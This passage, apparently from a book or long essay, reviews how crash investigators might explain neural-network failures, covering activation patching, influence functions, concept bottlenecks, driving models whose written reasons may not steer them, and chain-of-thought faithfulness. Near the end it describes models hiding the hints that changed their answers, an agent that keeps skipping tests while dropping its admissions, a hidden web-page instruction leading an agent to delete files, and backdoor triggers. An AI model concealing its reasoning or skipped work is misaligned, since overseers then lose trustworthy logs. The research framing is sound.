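Scene edits can identify what the network was reacting to, but engineers may also need to know where in the network the reaction went wrong. Activation patching tests this by overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

If a network missed a car, an engineer would run it on the crash image x and on a comparison image x′ that it gets right, ideally one that differs from x in only one respect. The engineer would save the activations from both runs, then run the network on x again, replacing a chosen activation a(x) with a(x′), its value from the comparison image. The remaining layers would then compute the output. Causal theorists write this replacement as do(a := a(x′)).

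Suppose a layer has one activation, c, for "car" and another, p, for "person beside the car", and the later layers compute a "vehicle" score of 2c − 3p. The system reports a vehicle if the score is at least 5.

| Run | c | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash image | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Comparison image, person edited out | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Crash image with c patched | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Crash image with p patched | 4 | 0 | 8 |

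The share of the difference that a patch recovers is

R = (patched score − crash score) / (comparison score − crash score)

which is 2/8, or 25 percent, for c and 6/8, or 75 percent, for p. Only the second patch brings the car back. The first one is informative too, because it shows that the later layers do use what the network knows about the car, which a probe could not have shown. The engineers would therefore train the network on people standing near stopped cars.

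Real networks spread their representation of a person over many activations, so engineers patch whole regions, layers or directions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusions can also depend on how researchers produce the second input and measure the output.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why setting an activation to zero, without making the comparison, can mislead. Suppose a unit in a language model has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one. The neutral value is 3, halfway between. Zero is three times as far from neutral as 2 is, in the same direction, so switching the unit off gives the later layers an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of removing the unit's information about truth.

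### Tracing the training data

Patching takes the weights as given. To find out which training examples made them what they are, an engineer could remove an example, train the network again from the beginning and look at the output. This is a but-for test too, but nobody can afford to repeat it for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

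I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation and L is the network's error on each. ∇L lists how fast that error changes with every weight, and H corrects for the curvature of the error. Leave H out and take a network with two weights. If the list is (2, 1) for the output and (3, −1) for the example, the influence is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Because this is positive, training on the example pushed the weights towards the output, and without it the output should have been less likely.

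The formula assumes that training has settled at a point of minimum error, which rarely happens in large networks. It is also often the wrong question to ask what removing one example would change. If the network learned to ignore unlit cars from a thousand nearly identical pictures, removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates on small language models. They removed every sentence that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, retrained the model, and kept the cases in which it no longer answered correctly. Then they checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, ranked the removed sentences highly. For one pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed. For another pattern, the figure was at most 30 percent, while a keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, it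 was at most 35 percent. When the question was about Paris being the capital of France, a typical "influential" sentence mentioned only Paris or only France.

Tracing an output to its training data is no easier in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite tests on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran an influence method on models with up to 70 billion weights, but with no more than 3.8 million training examples, a small fraction of what such a model normally learns from. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence estimates only weakly match the real effects of changing a language model's training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites others that found the estimates fragile and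 inaccurate on larger networks.

At today's network sizes, then, influence methods identify training examples that may have contributed to a decision. Engineers can confirm the effect of a group of pictures by retraining the network without it, which is realistic for a car's camera network but much less so for a leading language model. Even a perfect influence method could score only examples that exist. This limit matters in crash investigations because a network may miss an unlit car when its training data contained hardly any, and the method could not list the missing examples.

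### When several explanations pass

Explanations that contradict each other can also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two layers of three units, to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do this task alone, and on average 536 consistent ways to describe each part as a series of logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible.

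Interventions didn't identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two different procedures for the task and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effect that the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, in a combined 159 places. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median rising from 38 for layers of two units to 910,000 for layers of five. Giving a network several tasks at once reduced the number. They can't say how far these results carry over to large models, but in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

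All 85 parts gave the same answers to the same inputs, so an accident investigator can reach a finding such as "without the person, the network detects the car" without knowing which part is the real mechanism. The investigator would need to know which part it is to name the layer or circuit responsible.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how easily two experts could reach different explanations of the same behaviour. Mahale ran a standard tool for finding circuits on GPT-2 small, an old language model, with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Just under half produced a result, and a fixed program turned each result into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second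 most common located it in the late layers. Standardising the most influential setting reduced the disagreement only to 59 percent.

Mahale tested one small model on one task, and the circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size. Still, letting either side of a dispute pick the settings after seeing the results would be unwise. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the same worry about influence methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for patching that includes collecting the model version, code and random seeds, reproducing some of the results, and repeating the analysis with other measures and comparison inputs.

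### Backups and states that never occur

A part of the network can fail the but-for test even though it produced the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its effect and made up for some of the loss. This makes the disabled layer look less important than it was. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

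Ahmad and colleagues think that most of the compensation seen after a unit is removed comes from later units that push against the main signal all the time, rather than from a backup switching on. They found many such units in the four language models they studied. Suppose one unit adds 6 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 4 instead of 6. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 responded in proportion to the change in the main signal, and 52 of those worked against it. If this holds more widely, engineers could measure the opposition in advance and allow for it. Where there is a real backup, they have to patch both pathways together.

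Patching can also go wrong in the opposite way, by producing the expected answer through a route that the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a patch can create activations that no real input produces. Suppose that every natural pair of activations for stopped cars lies within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). One scene gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first activation from the first scene into the second gives (1, 1), which no real scene produces because it lies 1.41 from (0, 0). This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a part of the network that is otherwise dormant.

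Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models to test whether they could be detected. Measuring how unusual the patched activations were worked poorly, and on one task it did worse than guessing. Holding the later units within their normal ranges and checking whether the effect survived worked better, but this became unreliable when every unit stayed in its range and only the combination was abnormal.

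It is less clear how often this happens by itself. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful patches relied on later units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 percent on a grammar task in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, but those patches came from a method that trains them to succeed while avoiding the place where the real signal probably is. An investigator runs less risk of this problem when copying whole sets of activations from a real frame, perhaps one recorded a second earlier.

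### One crash and the average

Most of these methods have been right or wrong on average, and a crash happens once. Averages can still say something about a single case. If errors occur at a rate p₁ under some condition and p₀ without it, and the condition never prevents an error, then the share of errors under the condition that would not have happened otherwise is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Under the most extreme of Fahmy and colleagues' conditions, the error rate was about 94 percent, compared with about 13 percent for images drawn without a condition, which I use for p₀. These rates give an 86 percent probability that a failure under that condition would not have happened without it. For the mildest condition on the same network, the error rate was 20 percent, which gives a probability of about 36 percent. If a driver's face met the mild condition when the system failed, the system would more likely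 than not have failed anyway, even though the condition does cause failures in general.

With an exact replay, investigators can test the actual case instead of estimating. But one successful edit is weak evidence if the score was close to the threshold, because almost any change might have pushed it across. Repeating the edit on, say, 200 slightly shifted or brightened copies of the scene gives better evidence. If removing the person restores the detection in 190 copies and a meaningless edit does so in 10, the person mattered. If the counts are 110 and 95, the detection was unstable and the person made little difference.

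Language models also introduce randomness. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed a function's parameters, Gemma 3's mistakes fell from 26 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30. By the formula above, the old names were responsible for about 96 percent of the mistakes, but nobody can be certain that they caused any particular one.

### A cause good enough to choose a repair

Many engineers would reply that they don't need the one true explanation, only one good enough to choose a repair. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and suggest that explanations could be judged by how well they help people predict and control a system. Fahmy and colleagues' last step puts it to the test. They retrained each network with equal numbers of extra images chosen in three ways, and measured its accuracy on real photographs:

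| Network | Before | Random images | Images closest to the failure groups | Images meeting the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial features | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head position, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head position, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

The conditions led to the best repair every time, and nobody had to identify a circuit. The column for random images makes this convincing, because retraining changes a network in many ways at once, and even random images helped in the last row. If engineers retrain a network after a crash and find that it now detects the car, they should check how many networks retrained on unrelated images also detect it.

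The gains are probably somewhat overstated, though, because the researchers measured them on the same set of photographs that the failures came from, and for head position these photographs showed only one person. The best head-position network was still wrong 30 percent of the time.

So the engineers' reply is largely right, if someone tests the repair on varied versions of the crash and also on ordinary driving, to check that the network doesn't now brake for stopped cars that aren't there. It fails when two possible causes call for different repairs and the available tests can't distinguish between them. It also does little to help an investigator decide whether other manufacturers' cars have the same fault, because a repair can work without anyone knowing why.

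### When there is more than one cause

Even a flawless but-for test doesn't identify the cause that matters. It counts too many things as causes, including the driver's decision to leave home, because the crash wouldn't have happened without it. It can also reject real causes when two of them were each enough to produce the crash.

In Philadelphia, for example, Ford's cruise control had a rule against slowing for stationary vehicles at highway speed, and it also detected the Elantra late. Either was enough to keep it from slowing in time. Removing only one makes no difference, so investigators have to test changes in combination. Five suspected causes have 32 combinations, which would be practical to test in a replay but not on a test track.

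A network's error may pass the test and still not be the best thing to change. If a fleet had 100 similar crashes a year, training the network to recognise people beside stopped cars might have prevented the one under investigation and four others, while a driver monitoring system that detects phone use might prevent 40. In Tempe, leaving Volvo's own braking system on might well have saved the pedestrian even with Uber's classifier unchanged. A better classifier might have saved her too, but the car would still have had a distracted operator and no independent braking the next time the software failed to recognise something.

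## Can a network be built to state its own reasons?

To test causes one at a time, investigators need a working replay and a list of possible causes. Engineers could spare them some of this work by building readable reasons into the network. They can make every decision pass through a short list of named concepts, which the car can log, or they can train the network to generate written reasons as the car drives. A concept list limits what the network can base its decision on, whereas written reasons may have little or no influence on the decision.

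### Forcing the decision through concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first scores the input for concepts that people have labelled in the training data, such as "red light" or "pedestrian ahead", and the second computes the output from those scores alone. A probe on an ordinary network produces similar scores, but the network doesn't use the probe's scores to make its decision.

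In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published a way to add a bottleneck to a driving network that already exists. They call it the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, and the paper appeared in the journal Nature. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it fits into the middle of a planner. The planner's original weights stay frozen. A new concept layer, trained on 130 million labelled driving scenes, turns the planner's activations into readings for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer then uses the readings to score the possible trajectories, and the planner picks the one with the highest score. In outline,

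z = f(x),  c = g(z),  τ* = argmax R(τ, c)

where x is the scene, f is the frozen part of the planner, z is its activations, g is the concept layer, c is the list of readings, R is the reward layer and τ is a trajectory. "Argmax" means the trajectory for which R is largest. The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's choices, so that the car would drive much as before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping always scores 1 and driving on scores 5 − 8s − 6k, where s is the "stopped vehicle" reading and k is the "cyclist" reading. If s is 0.9 and k is 0, driving on scores −2.2, below the 1 for stopping, so the car stops. If an investigator sets s to 0, the score for driving on rises to 5, and the car would drive on. For this last step of the network, the but-for test takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require replaying the rest.

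### The cone and the cyclist

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two tests with a Motional vehicle and a safety driver. The team deliberately used an older experimental planner with known gaps. MIT News reports that the road tests took place on a private track, while Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, also mentions public roads around Las Vegas.

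In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which ruled out the explanation that any observer would have found most plausible. CW-Net's display showed a stopped vehicle ahead as the reason, although no such vehicle was there.

But the display did not explain the false reading. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. That may be right, but a kerb, a shadow or the car's position on the track could also have produced the reading, and the reading alone isn't enough to tell which did. CW-Net faithfully explains how the readings led to the trajectory, but it doesn't explain how the scene led to the readings. The cause of the false reading lies in the frozen part of the planner, which is as hard to interpret as before.

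The readings are often wrong about the road, too. In the team's first published figures, the concept layer had a precision of 23 percent and a recall of 77 percent. In 10,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a nearby cyclist, a layer with those rates would find 77 of the cyclists and report about 258 more that weren't there. It would raise a false alarm in only about 3 percent of the scenes without a cyclist, but most of the "cyclist" readings in the log would be false. An investigator therefore can't use the readings as a record of what was on the road, though they still show what the last layer used. In the cone test, the useful finding was that the reading was false.

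In the other test, the car always stopped in time to avoid a cyclist, so the safety driver believed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the "cyclist" reading stayed below 1 percent. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking procedure took over at close range. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing the low reading.

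A log of the car's movements would have made this look like a success. So would a log of detections, since the vehicle as a whole detected the cyclist properly, according to Tomov. CW-Net's readings revealed the fault in the planner before anyone was hurt, but they could not show why the car braked, because rules outside the planner caused the braking. An investigator with only these readings might have concluded that the car stopped for no reason. The log therefore also has to record which part of the vehicle was in control.

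CW-Net also improved people's predictions of what the car would do next, both for the safety driver and in an online study of 120 people that used real driving situations from Las Vegas. This is useful to someone who may have to take over driving, but predicting what a car will do is a different skill from finding the cause of a crash.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The guarantee that a decision depends only on the concepts is weaker than it sounds, because a concept score can contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a network has a single concept, "pedestrian", and the car should brake if the pedestrian is about to cross but not if she is waiting. If half of the pedestrians are about to cross, a network that used only the presence of a pedestrian could be right at most half the time. But after training, the concept layer might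 output 0.99 for pedestrians about to cross and 0.90 for those who are waiting, and the next layer could use that difference to get nearly every case right. In the log, both scores would look like a confident "pedestrian", even though the difference in the second decimal place decided whether the car braked.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts:

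Λ = max(accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

If the network in the example were right 95 percent of the time, Λ would be 45 percentage points.

Leakage also interferes with the but-for test. If an investigator changes the reading from 0.99 to exactly 1, the edit may overwrite the hidden information along with the concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that correcting the concepts in a leaky model can make its output less accurate.

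*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer relate to the pictures, and training the model again. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. Models that round each concept to yes or no did fall to about that level. But the label-free concept bottleneck, a well-known design with continuous scores, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its accuracy barely depended on what its concepts were named.

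With enough concepts, leakage requires hardly any training. If a layer has two activations, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" equal to a + b and a − b, the next layer can recover both activations exactly. If the concepts equal 7 and 1, for example, a is 4 and b is 3. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a general version of this for randomly chosen concepts. When the number of concepts is roughly proportional to the number of activations, a model can very probably still separate its categories as well as before. A long list of concepts may therefore be less informative than a short one.

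Rounding every score to yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, closes most of this channel. It also removes information the car may need, such as the degree of certainty in each concept. Some designers instead let extra information bypass the concepts, because restricting the final step to the concepts can make a model substantially worse at its task, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

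Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving ability differs by less than 1 percent from that of leading driving algorithms. If the reward layer receives the readings as percentages, and 77 percent of positive readings are false, then part of this performance might come from information that the concept names don't describe. Retraining with shuffled labels would be a good way to test this. CW-Net and the original planner could also disagree in some scenes despite the small average difference. If a car drove with the original planner and used CW-Net only for its log, the two could disagree in the scene that led to the crash.

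### Driving models that explain in words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the most studied. Before planning a path, these models write a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the first of them, says that reinforcement learning (training by reward) ensures that the text is consistent with the driving.

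A sentence like this is much easier to read than a list of activations, and it takes almost no storage. But the latest small version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, saves computing time by writing its reasoning only when needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A car that misses a hazard may well process the scene as routine, so the log could contain no reasoning for the seconds an investigator needs.

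Even when a model generates text, its trajectory may not depend on that text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that compute the text and the trajectory separately from the same visual features. In OneVL, an extra component generates the text, and the model computes the trajectory from other activations that exist before the text does. The text in such a model can't cause the driving, even if it matches what the car does.

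In other models, the trajectory could depend on the text, so researchers have to test whether it does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the meaning of a model's own text, for example from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", while the images stayed the same. They measured how far the planned path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase:

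Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase)

For scale, they compared this with the effect of blanking all the cameras. They also checked the unedited output, by counting how often a path ended up on the left when the text announced a move to the left, and the same for the right. The results for one set of recorded drives were:

| Model | Path went the stated way | Effect of changed meaning, compared with blank cameras |
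|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 1 to 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 2 to 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 14 to 19% |

AutoVLA's text matched its driving best but influenced it least. Deleting the text moved the path by 26 percent of the camera effect, more than any change to the text's meaning did, so AutoVLA seems to depend on having some text there, but not on its particular meaning. The text and the driving may both follow from the same images, so their agreement is poor evidence that the text explains the driving.

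The paths of the two Alpamayo models matched the direction given in their text about as often as chance would predict. This may be partly an artefact, because many of the moves described are small nudges around an obstacle, and on a curving road the end of the path may depend more on the curve than on the nudge. However, Manalu and colleagues also found individual cases in which removing an object from the images changed the text but left the path almost the same.

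Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5 in *VLADriveBench*. They put false text into models driving on an empty simulated road. When the text repeatedly described a car ahead, Alpamayo-1.5 travelled about 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it would have otherwise. Text telling it to accelerate made it plan to go slightly further. Feeding the model its own unaltered text through the same procedure didn't change its plans, so the procedure itself didn't cause these changes.

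Another model, ORION, produced text that matched its acceleration and braking better than Alpamayo's did. This agreement was misleading, because the text affected the driving but not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found a passage that made ORION plan to travel 0.44 metres less over three seconds. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, the effect was almost exactly the same. When they replaced the passage with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, the effect nearly doubled.

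The Uber test probably overstates how much Alpamayo's text matters. The simulator's images were unlike the real footage Alpamayo was trained on, which may have weakened the cameras' influence, and the empty road gave the model little to respond to. Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper bounds.

When there is something in the road, the text can matter much less. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead of Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts calling for a stop rose from 10 to 99 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the text, but it does show that the text can change almost completely with little change in the plan.

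Cercola and colleagues also located the fault. In their main set of simulated scenes, 58 percent of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. A probe could detect almost perfectly from the model's activations whether an obstacle was present, so the failure was not in detection. When the researchers gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and steered it away, the figure fell to 14.5 percent, so the generator could plan a stop. The plan mostly followed the car's recent speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned motion along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. After a crash, an investigator who had only the text "stop for the vehicle ahead" might start looking for a fault in the brakes.

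The reverse also happens. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

In the broadest comparison, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in unusual situations such as accidents, roadworks and bad weather. It compared the steering and acceleration described in each model's text with those in its planned path. At least one stated action was missing from the path in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, but only 14 percent of its texts matched the path completely. A single mismatch counted as a failure, and on average 56 percent of its stated actions did match. Hiding the text from the part of the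 model that generates the path made Alpamayo 2's driving marginally better.

Wagner and colleagues argue from the mismatches that the texts are more trustworthy for audits than people assume, because they contain sound plans that the models fail to carry out. For eight of the ten models, the driving usually improved when a simple program carried out the actions in the text instead of the planned path. That is encouraging for engineers who want to build a better car, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because a good plan that the car didn't follow can't explain what the car did.

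An investigator might also want to question the model after an accident, for example by asking whether the car would have gone ahead if the light had been red. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on more than 7,000 such questions about causes, mostly yes-or-no. The best model got 70.6 percent right, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no better at predicting how the path should change. If the investigator has a working replay, turning the light red in the images and seeing what happens is far more reliable than asking the model.

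### The chain of thought as an agent's log

An AI agent's chain of thought is a more plausible record of its reasons than an explanation written afterwards. A language model uses the reasoning it has already written to generate what comes next, so an early line in a long calculation can determine the result. But the model also does a lot of computation in its activations for every token, and this computation doesn't have to appear in the text.

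In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested how often a model's chain of thought omits a cause of its answer. The researchers asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The hint was a known cause of the answer in those cases, so they could check whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models revealed their use of the hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases.

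For an investigator, the hint could be an instruction hidden in a web page that an agent read before it deleted the wrong files. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the page influenced the agent, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the page. If the model reveals such influences 20 percent of the time and never reports one falsely, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 percent

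so the silence is almost worthless as evidence. If the model reveals them 90 percent of the time, the same silence reduces the chance to about 9 percent.

Models do seem to differ this much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 models with downloadable weights, which rated between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of their reasoning as faithful. Training method predicted a model's score better than its size did. These scores also depend on the test. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still contain other steps that mattered, and a model whose chain of thought readily includes hints from exam questions may leave out a shortcut it takes in its work.

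The statements in a chain of thought are more useful than its omissions because an investigator can test them. If an agent writes that it will delete a folder to free up space, and then deletes it, the investigator can remove that sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it still deletes the folder. The position of the sentence also matters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect on the answer 70 to 85 percent of the way through the reasoning, apparently because the answer was already settled.

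### How training can spoil the text

Many companies train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This training doesn't directly reward or penalize the written reasoning, so a model earns the full reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning omits how it got there. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which such training lowered the faithfulness of the reasoning by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same.

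Rewarding the text itself can do more damage. Suppose an agent skips a required test in 10 of 100 tasks and admits it in its reasoning 8 times, so engineers add a penalty for the admissions. The agent can avoid the penalty either by running the test or by no longer mentioning that it skipped it, and the reward is the same. Leaving out the admission is often the smaller change because the agent can keep skipping tests. The engineers may end up with an agent that still skips 10 tests but admits none, which makes the log look better than before.

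The same risk arises in driving. NVIDIA built a model called AlpaJudge that scores driving explanations in line with human ratings, and used these scores as rewards when training Alpamayo 2 Edge. Such rewards can train a model to mention the right pedestrian. But a judge that uses only the scene and the text can't detect whether the pedestrian influenced the path, so the model can raise its score by writing what people expect to read. In the billboard example, the car brakes for a billboard next to a cyclist, but the explanation that names the cyclist would score highest.

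Whether a reward harms the text depends on what it measures. Alpamayo-1.5 had training intended to make its text and driving agree, and in Uber's tests its text influenced the planned path three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo-R1's did. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference. A model can also earn a reward for agreement by fitting its text to a path it would have chosen anyway. To reward the text's influence on the path, engineers would have to change the text during training and check that the path changes accordingly.

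*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a driving model on paths chosen by a conventional rule-based planner, along with explanations of those choices. A program writes the explanations from the planner's own record of constraints and safety checks, so they give the planner's actual reasons, which most training data does not. The driving model is not guaranteed to learn the same connection between reasons and paths, so its explanations need the same tests as any other model's.

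### Should regulators require readable designs?

Concept bottlenecks would help most in end-to-end networks, where they would give recorders some intermediate results to log. Thirty concept readings, stored ten times a second at one byte each, take up 9 KB for half a minute. Investigators could also change a reading to test the network's final step. In the cyclist test, the readings exposed a dangerous fault without a crash.

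One drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts in advance. Readable labels didn't reveal why Uber's car in Tempe never recognised a pedestrian, and a bottleneck has the same weakness in any scene its designers didn't foresee. An unfamiliar object will either go unrecorded or be recorded as a mixture of concepts that don't fit.

A bottleneck can also make a network perform worse. Wagner and colleagues' program is a strict bottleneck, because it carries out the stated actions, so the words control the car. It improved the weaker models but lowered the scores of the two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, by 7 to 8 percent. Better explanations of crashes wouldn't justify making a car crash more often. Even this design doesn't make the stated reasons faithful. In "slow down because of the pedestrian", the program acts only on "slow down", and the pedestrian may have had nothing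 to do with the decision.

Since the drawbacks vary so much between designs, a general requirement to use concept bottlenecks would be premature. A rule that required only an explanation would be worse, because the easiest way to comply is to train a model to write plausible sentences. Regulators could instead require evidence for whatever reasons a manufacturer chooses to log. For a concept layer, that would include the results of training with shuffled labels. For text, the manufacturer would have to show how far the car's path moves when the text's meaning changes, in scenes with real hazards as well as on empty roads. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitoring whether the text and trajectory are consistent while the car is running. If the car also logged every mismatch, investigators would at least know when to disregard the text.

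## Do these explanations help people find the cause of a failure?

An accurate explanation helps an investigation only if someone can use it to find the cause. To test this, researchers need a failure whose cause they know and an investigator who doesn't know it. They have run such tests with volunteers in a laboratory, with networks they had sabotaged and, since 2025, with AI agents as the investigators.

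### Mock accidents with robots

RoboTIPS, a British research project, staged robot accidents to test the ethical black box, the recorder Winfield and Jirotka proposed. Volunteers played the people involved, and investigators who didn't know the script interviewed them and read the robot's log. In 2022, the project twice staged an accident in which a care robot apparently failed to call for help for an injured resident. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part both times, although the witnesses were not always reliable. In a 2023 scenario that included a software virus, investigators found out why a toy robot dog had begun to misbehave.

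The most fully documented case is from February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes a warehouse worker, "Paul", who wears an exoskeleton, a powered frame on his arms, to lift heavy boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him with the exoskeleton's extra strength, which Paul denies. Paul then carries on alone against his manager's advice, a box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

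The investigators used the log to settle the dispute about the box. Every value in it dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to stop the arms from freezing under load, which nobody would have proposed from the manager's account alone.

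Even so, a row of zeros could instead mean that the recorder had failed. After the exercise, the team proposed a "heartbeat", a regular log entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The zeros also don't show why the power failed.

Even with the log, the investigators could not tell whether Mike was pushed or tripped in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggests that Paul didn't push him. But because of a real fault that day, the recorder had missed the muscle sensor data, so the investigators could not be confident of this. Elbow readings taken once a second could also miss a quick shove, or one that came from the shoulder. Winfield and colleagues rate confidence in the findings on the scuffle as "reasonable", which seems generous given that uncertainty.

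The investigators regretted interviewing the witnesses before reading the log, which would have helped them ask more specific questions. They also found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on the team.

These exercises support recording what a robot senses and does, but they can't show how much the recorder helped, since no second team investigated the same accident without it. They also didn't test explanations of a neural network. The faults the organisers staged included a power cut and a virus, and an investigator can find either without knowing anything about a network's activations.

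### Hidden triggers and false cues

To test whether explanation methods can find a fault, researchers have to put one in the network themselves. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained an image classifier to respond wrongly to 12 hidden triggers, such as a small patch added to a picture. They then tried 16 heatmap methods on images that contained the triggers. An investigator might not have such images, but even with them, the methods often failed to point to the trigger.

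In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on false cues, then tested whether heatmaps, concept scores and rankings of influential training examples could reveal them. None of these methods was effective when the user didn't already know what the cue was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

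In the earlier success with fire hydrants, the heatmap highlighted a coloured dot, which Petsiuk and colleagues recognised as the fault because they had added it to the training images themselves. Someone who didn't know about the dot would have had to notice it and wonder whether it mattered.

### The auditing game

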